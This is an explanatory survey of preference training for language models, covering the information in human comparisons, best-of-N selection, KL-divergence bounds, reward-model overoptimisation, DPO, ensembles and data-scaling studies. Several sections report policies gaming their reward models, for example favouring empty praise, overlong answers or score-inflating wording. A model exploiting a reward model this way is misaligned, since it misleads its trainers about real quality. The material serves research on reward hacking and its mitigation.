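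They tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's original weights and trains a much smaller set of added weights, called an adapter. The model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 math problems, with answers checked automatically. At one bit per attempt, it could learn at most 320,000 bits from the run. The smallest adapter had 3 million trainable parameters, compared with 8 billion in the Llama model it modified, yet it learned as well as full fine-tuning. Adapters of different sizes also matched full fine-tuning in a larger experiment with Qwen3 8B, an open model from Alibaba. On supervised datasets, the smaller adapters fell behind as they ran out of capacity.

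By the same count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained on 5.3 million attempts, learned at most about 660 kilobytes. These figures are upper bounds, and a policy that never earns reward learns nothing. They also come from training with verifiable rewards. In preference training, a reward model gives the scores, so sampling 640,000 answers can extract more of what the reward model contains but can't add new information about the labellers.

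Counting only the picks leaves out the text that people compare. At one bit per token, two 300-token answers contain about 600 bits, so 20,000 such pairs contain about 1.5 megabytes, 600 times as much as the picks. How much this text matters depends on who wrote it. Answers written by the policy mostly contain things it could already produce, but if a stronger model wrote them, as can happen with the synthetic data in open recipes, DPO raises the probability of text that the policy might seldom have written itself. The prompts also carry information, because they determine which tasks the model practises.

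The picks also leave out everything the reward model learned before it saw any comparisons. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom". Across ten leading reward models, those built on Llama similarly ranked words about achievement higher, while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships.

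The team found the same difference in the word probabilities of the pretrained models, before any preference training. The difference was hard to remove when they trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. A reward model's scores therefore depend partly on its base model, and human comparisons adjust preferences that are already there.

This helps explain why a few kilobytes can be enough. Singling out one of a million existing options takes only 20 bits. A pretrained model that can already write in many styles only needs to learn which one people want, which takes much less information than learning to write. The 2026 blog post makes a similar argument about reinforcement learning in general. Pretraining supplies far more bits, but most of them concern predicting words that have little to do with the task, while every bit of reward concerns success at it. The post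 describes itself as speculative and assumes that the reward measures exactly what the trainers want. A reward model fitted to noisy comparisons doesn't, so some of its bits are misleading.

### Why fresh comparisons help

A reward model's mistakes can be harmless at first and become serious once the policy is trained on its scores. Suppose the presenter prompt has another possible reply, full of empty praise, which the old policy gives once in a thousand tries. It should get a reward of 0, but the reward model was trained on hardly anything like it and gives it 8. If labellers compare pairs sampled from the old policy, only about one pair in 500 will contain this reply and a different one. Comparisons gathered before the policy is trained are therefore unlikely to correct the score.

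With β at 1, the reweighting formula makes the empty praise 56% of the policy's replies. If the team collects comparisons on the new policy's outputs, about half the pairs compare the empty praise with something else. Labellers reject it, the reward model learns to score it lower, and the next update makes it rare again. Christiano and colleagues' Pong agents never got this kind of correction because all their labels came from the start of training.

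*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) argues that the range of outputs in the dataset (its coverage) limits how efficient offline training can be, while online training extends that range as the policy changes. Swamy and colleagues also call their method online, but they sampled new summaries without collecting new judgements, so their reward model, including its mistakes, stayed the same. A new human comparison adds information about the kinds of outputs the policy now produces.

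How often to update the models depends partly on how much computation is available. Asghari and colleagues tried collecting 25,600 comparisons at a time, retraining the reward model and the policy from their starting points after each batch. Shorter intervals generally work better, but retraining from scratch each time soon requires a lot of computation. Their online version instead makes small updates to both models after every 64 comparisons. Its most elaborate form, which also selects which answers to compare, needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training on 200,000.

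To choose a pair, that version attaches 100 small networks to the reward model and looks for the two answers on which their predictions vary most. For a prompt asking whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral". A labeller's choice between the first two would be close to a coin flip, so it would be hard to predict, but knowing it would improve the reward model almost not at all. Disagreement among the networks is a better guide than unpredictability because another label could resolve it.

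In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used disagreement among several reward models to select clips, though this made performance worse on some tasks. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, estimate uncertainty with less computation by using only the reward model's last layer, which has about 512 parameters. On a mathematical test problem, they needed the fewest comparisons when they gave equal weight to uncertain pairs and to pairs of strong candidates. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that, for agents learning from a fixed dataset, the most valuable labels are those that reduce uncertainty about situations the best policy would encounter.

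*AERO* (2026) sends a pair to an outside judge only when its reward models disagree about it. When they agree, they label the pair themselves. The policy trains on both kinds of label, but the reward models train only on the judge's, because their errors would gradually build up if they trained on their own labels.

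## Why do the gains come early and then flatten or reverse?

When a team keeps optimising against the same reward model without collecting new comparisons, quality usually rises quickly, then slowly, and eventually falls. The fast start doesn't require the model to learn anything, because quality also rises quickly at first with best-of-N sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of N responses without training the model.

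### Picking the best of N

If the quality of a model's answers to a prompt follows a normal distribution and a perfect judge keeps the best of N, the expected gain is the expected maximum of N draws. That is 0.56 standard deviations above the mean for N = 2 and 1.77 for N = 16.

The distance from the original model depends only on N, because the judge uses nothing but rank. Label each answer with its percentile u, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single random answer is equally likely to land at any percentile. The best of N has density N·u^(N−1), since the other N − 1 answers must all fall below it. The KL divergence is the average of ln(N·u^(N−1)) over the answers the judge keeps, and the average of ln u over those answers is −1/N. That gives the usual formula:

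KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

Mroueh (2024) derives it in much the same way in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*. The table also gives the largest gain any method could achieve at each distance, using a bound derived below.

| N | KL divergence (nats) | Expected gain (standard deviations) | Largest possible gain at that KL | Win rate against a single answer |
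|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 67% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 94% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.83 | 3.02 | 99.6% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 4.27 | 4.47 | over 99.99% |

The second sample adds 0.56 standard deviations. Going from 16 samples to 256 adds 1.06, so those 240 extra samples add less than twice as much as the second did. The win rate flattens even sooner. A single rival answer beats the best of N samples only if it is the best of all N + 1, so the win rate is N/(N + 1), which rises by less than six percentage points between N = 16 and N = 256.

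*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the KL formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper limit. If a model has two possible answers, each with probability one half, then always giving the better one puts it 0.69 nats from where it started. That is the furthest it can get, but the formula's value keeps growing with N. The error is tiny when every answer is improbable, as long answers usually are. It is at most 2N(N − 1) times the probability of the most likely answer, so for N = 16 and no answer more likely than one in a million, it is under 0.0005 nats.

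### Why the gain grows like a square root

The bound follows from the previous section, which rewrote the training objective as β log Z minus a term that can't be negative. No policy can therefore score above β log Z. For a policy K nats from the reference, this means

mean reward − βK ≤ β ln(average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy)

If rewards under the reference policy are normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the right-hand side equals μ + σ²/(2β). Moving βK across and subtracting μ gives

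gain ≤ βK + σ²/(2β)

This holds for every positive β, so we can choose the value that makes the limit tightest, which is β = σ/√(2K). The two terms are then equal, and

gain ≤ σ√(2K)

A policy that reaches this limit has the same bell curve of rewards as before, shifted upwards. A shift of g standard deviations requires a KL divergence of g²/2 nats, so the first standard deviation requires half a nat, the second another 1.5 and the third another 2.5. A small shift adds little divergence because the old and new curves overlap almost completely, so the model only has to give good answers slightly more often. A larger shift requires the model to rely on answers that used to be rare, and the KL divergence rises with how rare they were.

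Mroueh proves the bound for any reward whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, and points out that a better training algorithm can't exceed it. Best-of-N already achieves more than 90% of the bound in every row of the table. The gain is also proportional to σ, so preference training can't improve a model much if its answers are all about equally good.

A steep early curve is weak evidence that a model is learning quickly, because selection alone also produces one. But the square-root bound never decreases, so it can't explain why quality eventually falls.

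### Measuring the rise and fall

The fall shows up in practice. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022), reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation could typically reach about 10 nats before true quality started to drop. Best-of-N would need about 60,000 samples to get that far. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

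Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton mapped the whole curve in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold judge was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The team trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of those labels and kept the rest for testing. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The team then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each proxy and tracked the gold score as the model moved away from its starting point. With d standing for √KL, two formulas fitted the results:

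best-of-N: gold gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are constants that the team fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient in the training objective. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score climbs, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down.

The team chose the best-of-N formula after seeing data only up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-N up to N = 60,000, and the formula predicted the results well.

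The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where its slope, α − β − β ln d, is zero. This happens at d\* = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd\*. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.4, d\* is about 4.48, so the peak comes at d\*², or about 20 nats.

| KL divergence (nats) | Gold gain | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 56% |
| 5 | 1.52 | 85% |
| 20 | 1.79 | 100% |
| 80 | 1.11 | 62% |
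| 148 | 0 | 0% |

The 85% doesn't depend on the invented values. At a quarter of the peak's KL, d is half of d\*, and the formula gives (1 + ln 2)/2 of the peak gain for any α and β. The best-of-N formula gives 75%. The team found that without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a run reaches a quarter of the peak's KL in about half the steps it needs to reach the peak. The other half of those steps would then bring only the last 15% of the gain.

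The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right near the start, because its slope is infinite at d = 0. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, but found the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse. If gold scores are normal with a standard deviation of one, the gain predicted with the invented constants exceeds the σ√(2K) limit whenever K is below about 0.13 nats.

Larger proxies delayed the fall. In reinforcement learning, α barely changed with proxy size, while β shrank as the proxy grew. The peak depends exponentially on α/β, so a modest change in β moves it a long way. In the invented example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106. Increasing the size of the policy barely moved the peak. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better and gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. The team tried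 only those two policy sizes.

These experiments used a single collection of prompts and mostly default training settings. The gold labels contained no noise, and a gold model can't show what happens when human judges are misled. Later work has filled only some of these gaps. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall under reinforcement learning with OPT, a family of open models from Meta. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, both noisy and noise-free labels, and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. It tested best-of-N directly, but instead of running reinforcement learning, it applied the ideal reweighting formula to answers already sampled from the reference policy. It leaves human preferences and actual policy training to future work. The reinforcement-learning formula is therefore still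 much less tested than the best-of-N formula, even though it is more relevant to deployed models.

### What turns the curve down

Ordinary noise in a reward model flattens the curve without reversing it. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, both normal and with the same variance. On average, half of any improvement in the score is real and half comes from the error. Best-of-16 then improves true quality by 1.25 standard deviations, compared with 1.77 without noise, and best-of-256 improves it by 2.00, compared with 2.83. The noise reduces both gains by the same factor, so extra samples still help. Gao and colleagues prove a general version of this and conclude that the falls they saw must have some other cause.

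The team attributes this mostly to optimisation producing answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. Optimisation then keeps making the policy's answers longer after extra length stops improving them. The team had seen this in other experiments, where optimised models wrote very long answers to prompts that called for short ones.

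The previous section's replies to the panicking presenter show how one such error can produce the whole hump. The model gives the empty praise once in a thousand tries. That reply deserves a score of 0 but gets 8, while the excellent reply gets 3. The next table applies best-of-N to the same starting probabilities.

| N | Chance of picking the empty praise | Average reward-model score | Average true reward |
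|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 2.21 | 2.08 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 3.24 | 2.74 |
| 256 | 22.6% | 4.13 | 2.32 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 6.16 | 1.10 |

Up to N = 16, the score and the true reward rise almost together, so the problem is hard to see in early results. The bad reply is rare enough that most small samples don't include it, but nearly all large ones do, and the reward model picks it whenever it appears. Mroueh reaches the same conclusion mathematically. If the proxy's overestimate grows as the policy drifts, the upper limit on the gold gain becomes the square-root term minus a penalty for the overestimate.

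Gao and colleagues give a real example with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A 12-million-parameter proxy scored a sponge highest among 10 answers and a confused description of a tornado highest among 100. The proxy's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Among 30,000 answers, the proxy scored a pothole highest. The gold model rated the pothole slightly above the sponge, so its scores for riddle answers were imperfect too. Results on single prompts are often this erratic, and the curves are smooth only when averaged over many prompts.

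### The same hump without a reward model

DPO training can go too far in the same way. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

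Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. When the KL penalty was weak, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data and then got worse. The decline began before they had seen most of the comparisons, so repeated exposure to the same examples can't explain it.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-N formula, fitted about as well. The experiment is therefore good evidence that win rates rise and then fall, but it gives little support for any exact formula.

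The 1-billion-parameter models deteriorated almost immediately. IPO held up better than the other methods, and the largest IPO model showed little or no decline. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers widens, so training always favours a wider gap, whereas IPO targets a fixed one. Penalising length changed the curve but didn't remove its rise and fall.

It was hard to tell from the training statistics when to stop. Among models of the same size, neither a model's loss nor its accuracy at ranking pairs of answers was clearly related to its win rate.

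The team's explanation is that many different policies fit the comparisons equally well. Suppose there are three possible replies, and the first two have been compared twice, with each winning once. DPO's loss is minimized whenever the probabilities of those two replies change by the same factor from the reference policy. If they start out equal, giving each a probability of one half minimizes the loss, but so does giving almost all the probability to the third reply, which nobody has judged, and splitting the rest equally. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible replies. In a small simulation, the team saw the probabilities of the compared replies fall while some replies outside the data gained substantial probability.

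### Penalties and ensembles

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty worked like stopping early. It could prevent the damage that comes from drifting too far, but it didn't raise the peak gold score. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, but at any given distance, the gold score was no better than without the penalty. The team warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

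An ensemble of reward models can help more because it changes the scores themselves. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. In some experiments, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They combined the scores in three ways: the average, the lowest, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

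Suppose four of the models give the empty praise a score of 8 and the fifth gives it 0. The average is 6.4, still above the excellent reply's 3, so the policy would keep producing empty praise. Using the lowest score, 0, removes the problem. In the experiments with noisy labels, best-of-N still overoptimised against the average, but the team saw no overoptimisation with either of the cautious rules, even at 12,500 samples. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles improved final best-of-N performance by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

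Overoptimisation was harder to control with reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced it, but stopped it only with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

An ensemble can't correct a mistake that all its members share. The five reward models had the same training data and the same pretrained starting point, so shared mistakes are likely, particularly if some of their preferences come from pretraining. Running several large reward models also takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* describes a version that needs less, using one network with three output layers that each give a score. This network achieved gold scores similar to those of three full reward models.

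How well a KL penalty works also depends on how rare extreme scoring errors are. Suppose one answer in a million gets a mistaken score of 1,000. If training makes such answers come up once in 200 tries, the average score rises by 5 points, yet the policy moves less than 0.04 nats from the reference policy. With normally distributed scores, raising the average by five standard deviations would require a move of 12.5 nats. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that when errors have heavy enough tails, a policy can get an arbitrarily high score while staying almost no distance from the reference policy and performing no better. But if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty keeps improving true quality.

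The two open reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that one of the models would overrate. Producing the best example 1% of the time would have moved the policy about 13 nats and raised the score by only 0.02 points, which is very inefficient. But they doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice, and conclude that the KL penalty can't be the only reason preference training works.

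All these remedies keep the original comparisons. Retraining the reward model on fresh ones addresses the cause, and Gao and colleagues estimate how much it might help. If α and β stay the same in every round and the distances in d add up, splitting a run into k rounds adds βd ln k to the gold gain. With the invented constants, two rounds covering the same 20 nats would gain 3.03 instead of 1.79. They didn't test this prediction, and they expect it to fail once the rounds become too short. In the invented example, it must fail by the time the run is split into 13 rounds, because the predicted gain then exceeds the maximum possible, σ√(2K).

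## How much does more preference data buy?

In preference training, "more data" can mean more comparisons or more prompts. Collecting more comparisons takes more of the labellers' time. A team can instead keep its existing comparisons and train the policy on more prompts, with the same reward model scoring the answers. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) added prompts in *Does RLHF Scale?*, as did Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, by Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias at MIT, and the work by Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind are about adding comparisons.

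| Study | What the team increased | Policies trained | Judge of the result | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | prompts, to over 200,000 | 9 to 200 billion parameters | mostly reasoning benchmarks | early gains, then a plateau |
| Shen and colleagues | prompts, from 1 million to 6 million | about 25 and 150 billion parameters | the company's own tests, plus some human ratings | no gain from 5 million extra prompts |
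| *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* | comparisons, from 600 to 300,000 | none | a 70-billion-parameter reward model | gain grows roughly like √(log M) for M comparisons |
| Asghari and colleagues | simulated choices, up to 200,000 | 9 billion parameters | the model that simulated the choices | under 20,000 choices online match 200,000 offline |

### More prompts for the same reward model

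Hou and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, trained a 9-billion-parameter GLM4 model on more than 200,000 prompts. Its scores on MATH and LiveCodeBench rose quickly at first and then almost stopped, although its reward kept climbing. The models are now obsolete, but the pattern fits the curves in the previous section. These runs added no new comparisons, so the plateau shows how much a policy can gain from one fixed reward model and doesn't rule out gains from more comparisons.

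The reward model kept improving with more data. Researchers trained it on solutions to about 11,000 maths questions and tested how well it picked the best of N answers. More questions and more solutions per question both helped, but for the same total number of solutions, having more questions helped more.

Those maths labels marked solutions as right or wrong, and the reward models in the main experiments were also trained partly on such labels. About 60% of the team's data was maths and code. The plateau therefore describes results on reasoning tests, with a reward that mixes correctness and preference. On AlignBench, a Chinese-language test of chat quality, policies trained with a 9-billion-parameter reward model did better than those trained with a 32-billion-parameter one. The team suspect that the larger model overfitted noise in the preference labels.

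The benefit of sampling more answers to each prompt also levelled off quickly. With the smaller reward model, the policy's average on five benchmarks rose from 50.7 after SFT to 52.3 with four answers per prompt and 53.0 with sixteen. With the larger one, it reached 53.5 with four answers and 53.6 with sixteen, so switching to the larger reward model helped more than sampling four times as many answers.

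Larger policies also gained less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one. This may be partly because the larger policy started with higher scores and had less room to improve. The gains also shrank for larger policies with a 200-billion-parameter reward model, so using a reward model much smaller than the policy could contribute to the drop but is probably not the only cause.

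Shen and colleagues at ByteDance tried a much larger increase, adding five million prompts to their original million. The new prompts were mainly for maths, coding, instruction following and creative writing. The smaller model's overall score was 37.7 with or without them. Performance on the enlarged set peaked at around 3,500 training steps, then slowly declined.

To find out why, the team looked at the rewards. Their main reward model compared each answer with a reference answer and gave 0.5 if the two were equally good. The references should have been hard to beat, since they were correct solutions for reasoning tasks and the best of several SFT answers for everything else. Yet the policy scored above 0.5 on about 90% of the new prompts. The team read the high-scoring answers and found that many were worse than the references and contained wording patterns that inflated the score. Most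 of the new prompts had further trained the policy to exploit the reward model.

The team then kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, which were harder to learn from and harder to exploit. They also moved maths and coding to the start of training. Together, these changes raised the overall score from 37.7 to 38.8 for the smaller model and from 49.7 to 50.8 for the larger. Human raters also scored the larger model higher, at 67.6 instead of 64.4.

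Performance fell when the team raised the share of new prompts from 10% to 20% or 50%. A larger share also lets in prompts with higher scores, so the amount of data and its quality changed together, and the result doesn't show that extra data is harmful in itself. Comparing random samples of different sizes would separate the two effects.

Training seems to keep helping for longer when the reward is harder for the policy to exploit. On tasks with automatic checks, such as running the code, test scores rose throughout training. Scores rose until about step 2,800 on tasks where the reward model could see a correct solution, but only until about step 2,100 on tasks where its reference was another model's answer. Even at its best, ordinary RLHF did only about as well as picking the highest-scoring of five answers from the SFT model.

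### What another comparison adds

A reward model trained on more comparisons should be harder to exploit, and Aouad and colleagues worked out how much this could help. In their theoretical model, every possible answer has a hidden reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The trainers compare M pairs of answers and then choose one answer. The pairs contain at most 2M different answers, and the comparisons give no information about any others, so the trainers can do no better than choose the best of 2M answers. The expected reward of the best of n answers grows like σ√(2 ln n), so the gain can't grow faster than √(ln M), no matter how they train the reward model.

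With K for the KL divergence that the trainers allow, the full limit combines this with the square-root bound from the previous section:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

Here p is the share of all answers that are relevant to any one prompt, a proxy for how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to others. Improvement is limited by either the number of comparisons or how far the policy is allowed to move, whichever is the tighter limit. More comparisons don't help if the policy can't move far, and letting it move further doesn't help if the reward model was trained on too few comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons justify letting the policy move only about 2.3 nats further.

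To show that a team can achieve this kind of growth, the proof picks a set of answers and compares every pair in it. Ranking 200 answers this way takes about 20,000 comparisons, and ranking 632 takes about 200,000. The best of 200 is on average 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 632 is 3.11 above it. In this construction, ten times the labelling improves the result by 13%. The pure form of the law gives nearly the same answer:

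√(ln 200,000 / ln 20,000) = √(12.21 / 9.90) ≈ 1.11

Training on ten times as much data increases the gain by about 11%. If training on 20,000 comparisons gives a 75% win rate, then by the Bradley–Terry formula, training on 200,000 would give a 77% win rate.

The experiments used 1,000 prompts from Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 600 answers to each prompt, which gave 300 separate pairs per prompt, and a 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled each pair. The team trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They then used each one for best-of-N on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gain at any N up to 8,192.

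Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted the results badly. For the smallest reward model, with 0.6 billion parameters and noise-free labels, M explained 57% of the variation in peak gain and √M explained 80%, while √(log M) explained 99.2% and log M explained 99.0%. When the team added noise that changed about a third of the labels, log M fitted slightly better than √(log M), explaining 95.4% against 95.1%. For the two larger reward models with noise-free labels, √(log M) fitted better than log M by a small but statistically significant margin.

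The near-tie matters for anyone deciding how much data to buy, because under a pure log M law, ten times the data would increase the gain by 23% instead of 11%. Neither percentage comes directly from the fitted curves, which also include a free constant. More data could also help more when comparisons carry over poorly between prompts. For instance, if p is one in a thousand, the theoretical limit rises by 27% between 20,000 and 200,000 comparisons.

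The experiment always added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 pairs for each, so it can't show the effect of collecting more or fewer pairs per prompt. It also used no human judges and trained no policies.

Ziegler and colleagues' style experiments with GPT-2 offer a rough check with human judges. The pure law predicts 8% more gain when the number of choices rises from 5,000 to 20,000, so the model trained on more data should have won about 54% of direct comparisons. It won 52% and 53%. This is weak evidence for the law, because zero gain would fit almost as well, but it suggests how a fourfold increase in data could look worthless.

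### Human labels by the million

Online forums produce human judgements on the scale of 15 million comparisons, while no lab pays for that many careful ones. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange and treated the one with more net votes as preferred. They trained reward models on about 15 million such pairs, starting from Qwen models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and tested them on comparisons from other sources.

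The effect of extra data depended on what the tests measured. On tests where one answer was off-topic or contained a planted error, the loss kept falling as a power of the amount of data. On maths, coding and knowledge questions with correct answers, the 72-billion-parameter model kept improving as data was added, but the smallest model didn't improve on any of them. On tests of which answer people liked better, including votes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena), more data didn't help at any model size and sometimes made predictions worse.

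Part of the reason is answer length. Very early in training, the reward model predicted the voters' choice 82% of the time when they had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% when they had preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the first group then hardly changed, while accuracy on the second rose slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. The model first learned that longer answers usually win, then used most of its data to learn the exceptions. A judge that favors long answers gives little credit for those exceptions. When the team used the 72-billion-parameter reward model to pick the best of 256 answers, the AlpacaEval score peaked after only 600,000 pairs. On Arena Hard, where the AI judge is instructed to value concise answers, the score improved up to 10 million pairs.

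The votes could also replace more expensive labels. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three standard preference datasets of increasing size and used it to pick the best of 64 answers to each Arena Hard question.

| Comparisons in the dataset | Arena Hard score without forum votes | Arena Hard score after training on forum votes |
|---|---|---|
| about 7,000 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
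| about 100,000 | 67.9 | 72.1 |
| about 800,000 | 72.4 | 74.6 |

Models trained on forum votes and then on 7,000 careful comparisons did better than models trained on 100,000 careful comparisons without the forum votes. The datasets differ in more than size, so comparing results down a column shows only roughly how much more data helps.

The source of the labels also mattered. A reward model trained on 800,000 pairs from StackExchange chose the preferred answer 77% of the time on one benchmark, while one trained on the same number from Reddit did so 60% of the time. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets. They also found that quality mattered, since adding 12 million unchecked pairs barely improved their reward model, while adding checked pairs kept improving it.

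Human annotators, who could use search engines and other tools, verified a small part of this data. Language models then labelled more pairs, using similar human-labelled examples as a guide. To focus on the reward model's weak spots, the team looked for up to eight similar pairs to label whenever the model got a human-labelled pair wrong, but only one when it got a pair right with 90% confidence. They kept 26 million pairs. Their best 8-billion-parameter model built on Qwen3 averaged 79.3 on seven tests, while the strongest earlier open model in their comparison, which had 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8.

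These projects mostly measured how well a reward model predicts preferences. Neither team trained a series of policies on growing numbers of human comparisons and then asked people to judge the policies, which would be the most direct test of the √(log M) law.

### Choosing which answers to compare

Asghari and colleagues tried to get more from each comparison. Their offline baseline used only choices between the SFT model's answers, while their online versions kept updating both models as new choices came in.

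At first, performance during online training rose for some time and then collapsed, which the team say also happened with earlier online methods. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse but gave worse results. The team solved the problem by adding a small positive number, which they call an "affirmative nudge", to the training signal for every answer.

Without the nudge, the signal is +0.23 for the warm reply to the panicking presenter and −0.23 for the blunt one. Adding a nudge of 0.05 (an invented figure) changes the signals to +0.28 and −0.18. Of the two replies the policy wrote, training still favours the warm one, but it now raises that reply's probability more than it lowers the blunt one's.

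The team don't explain why this prevents the collapse. One plausible reason is that lowering one answer's probability must raise the probability of other text, which may be text that nobody has judged. Rafailov and colleagues saw this happen in a small DPO simulation. Hou and colleagues also had trouble with stability in some runs, and improved it by shrinking negative rewards while leaving positive ones unchanged.

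The most elaborate online version also selected pairs of answers on which its 100 small networks disagreed. One prompt asked for the main reason an article gave for the 1933 US order against hoarding gold. The least useful pair was two almost identical sentences. The answers in the most useful pair gave the same reason, but one supported it with a list of background points and the other with a quotation from the article. A choice between those two would help the reward model learn which kind of support people prefer.

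The tenfold reduction in labels is for the whole system, so it can't all be due to the choice of pairs. Only the online versions had the nudge, and they also trained on the best and worst of sixteen answers as ranked by the reward model, while the offline version trained on random pairs. Even with randomly chosen pairs, online training was much better than offline training.

The reward model that simulated the human choices also calculated the win rates, on 1,000 new prompts, so a policy that learned to exploit that model's quirks would have appeared to improve. The simulated choices also reflected a single consistent set of preferences plus random noise, which is easier to learn than the preferences of a group of people who disagree. The team argue that because the reward model is much larger than the policy, its choices are complex enough for the results to hold with real human choices.

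By contrast, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that actively selecting pairs gave almost no improvement in win rate over random pairs, and each round took about 20 times as long. The study trained models with up to 7 billion parameters using online DPO, with labels from AI judges. When the model was Qwen3 1.7B and the judge was a strong reward model, models trained with either method won only 50% to 60% of comparisons against the starting model.

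The two results are less contradictory than they look, because the teams selected different things. Oh and colleagues picked the prompts on which the policy's answers varied most, then the pairs with the largest gap between the two scores implied by the policy. The policy already strongly favors one answer in those pairs, whereas Asghari and colleagues looked for pairs on which their networks' outputs differed. The extra computing time also matters less when a label requires several minutes of an expert's attention than when it comes from an AI judge.

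Active selection did improve stability in Oh and colleagues' experiments. On a harmlessness task, Gemma 2B, the most fragile of their models, lost about 10 points of benchmark accuracy on average with random pairs, because some runs collapsed. It lost no accuracy with active selection and the same judge.

Other work generally favours choosing comparisons carefully when labels are scarce. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) reports that adaptive sampling estimates preferences more efficiently than random sampling under a tight labelling budget. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) bounds the number of labels needed according to the difficulty of the particular problem rather than the worst case. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* proves that, in a simplified setting, the total reward lost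 over T rounds of feedback grows no faster than T^((β+1)/(β+2)), where β sets the balance between reward and staying near the reference policy. When β is 1, ten times as many rounds cut the bound on average loss per round by slightly more than half.

### Does a tenfold saving contradict the √(log M) law?

When extra labels add little, a modest improvement in the training method can replace many of them. If ten times the data adds only 11% to the gain, a method that gets 11% more gain from 20,000 comparisons matches ordinary training on 200,000, saving 90% of the labels.

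The MIT proof also assumes that the trainers choose all pairs without knowing anything about the rewards. Asghari and colleagues break that assumption, because each choice affects which answers they compare next. Aouad and colleagues leave this kind of adaptive collection to future work, but a simple case in their theoretical model shows how much data it could save.
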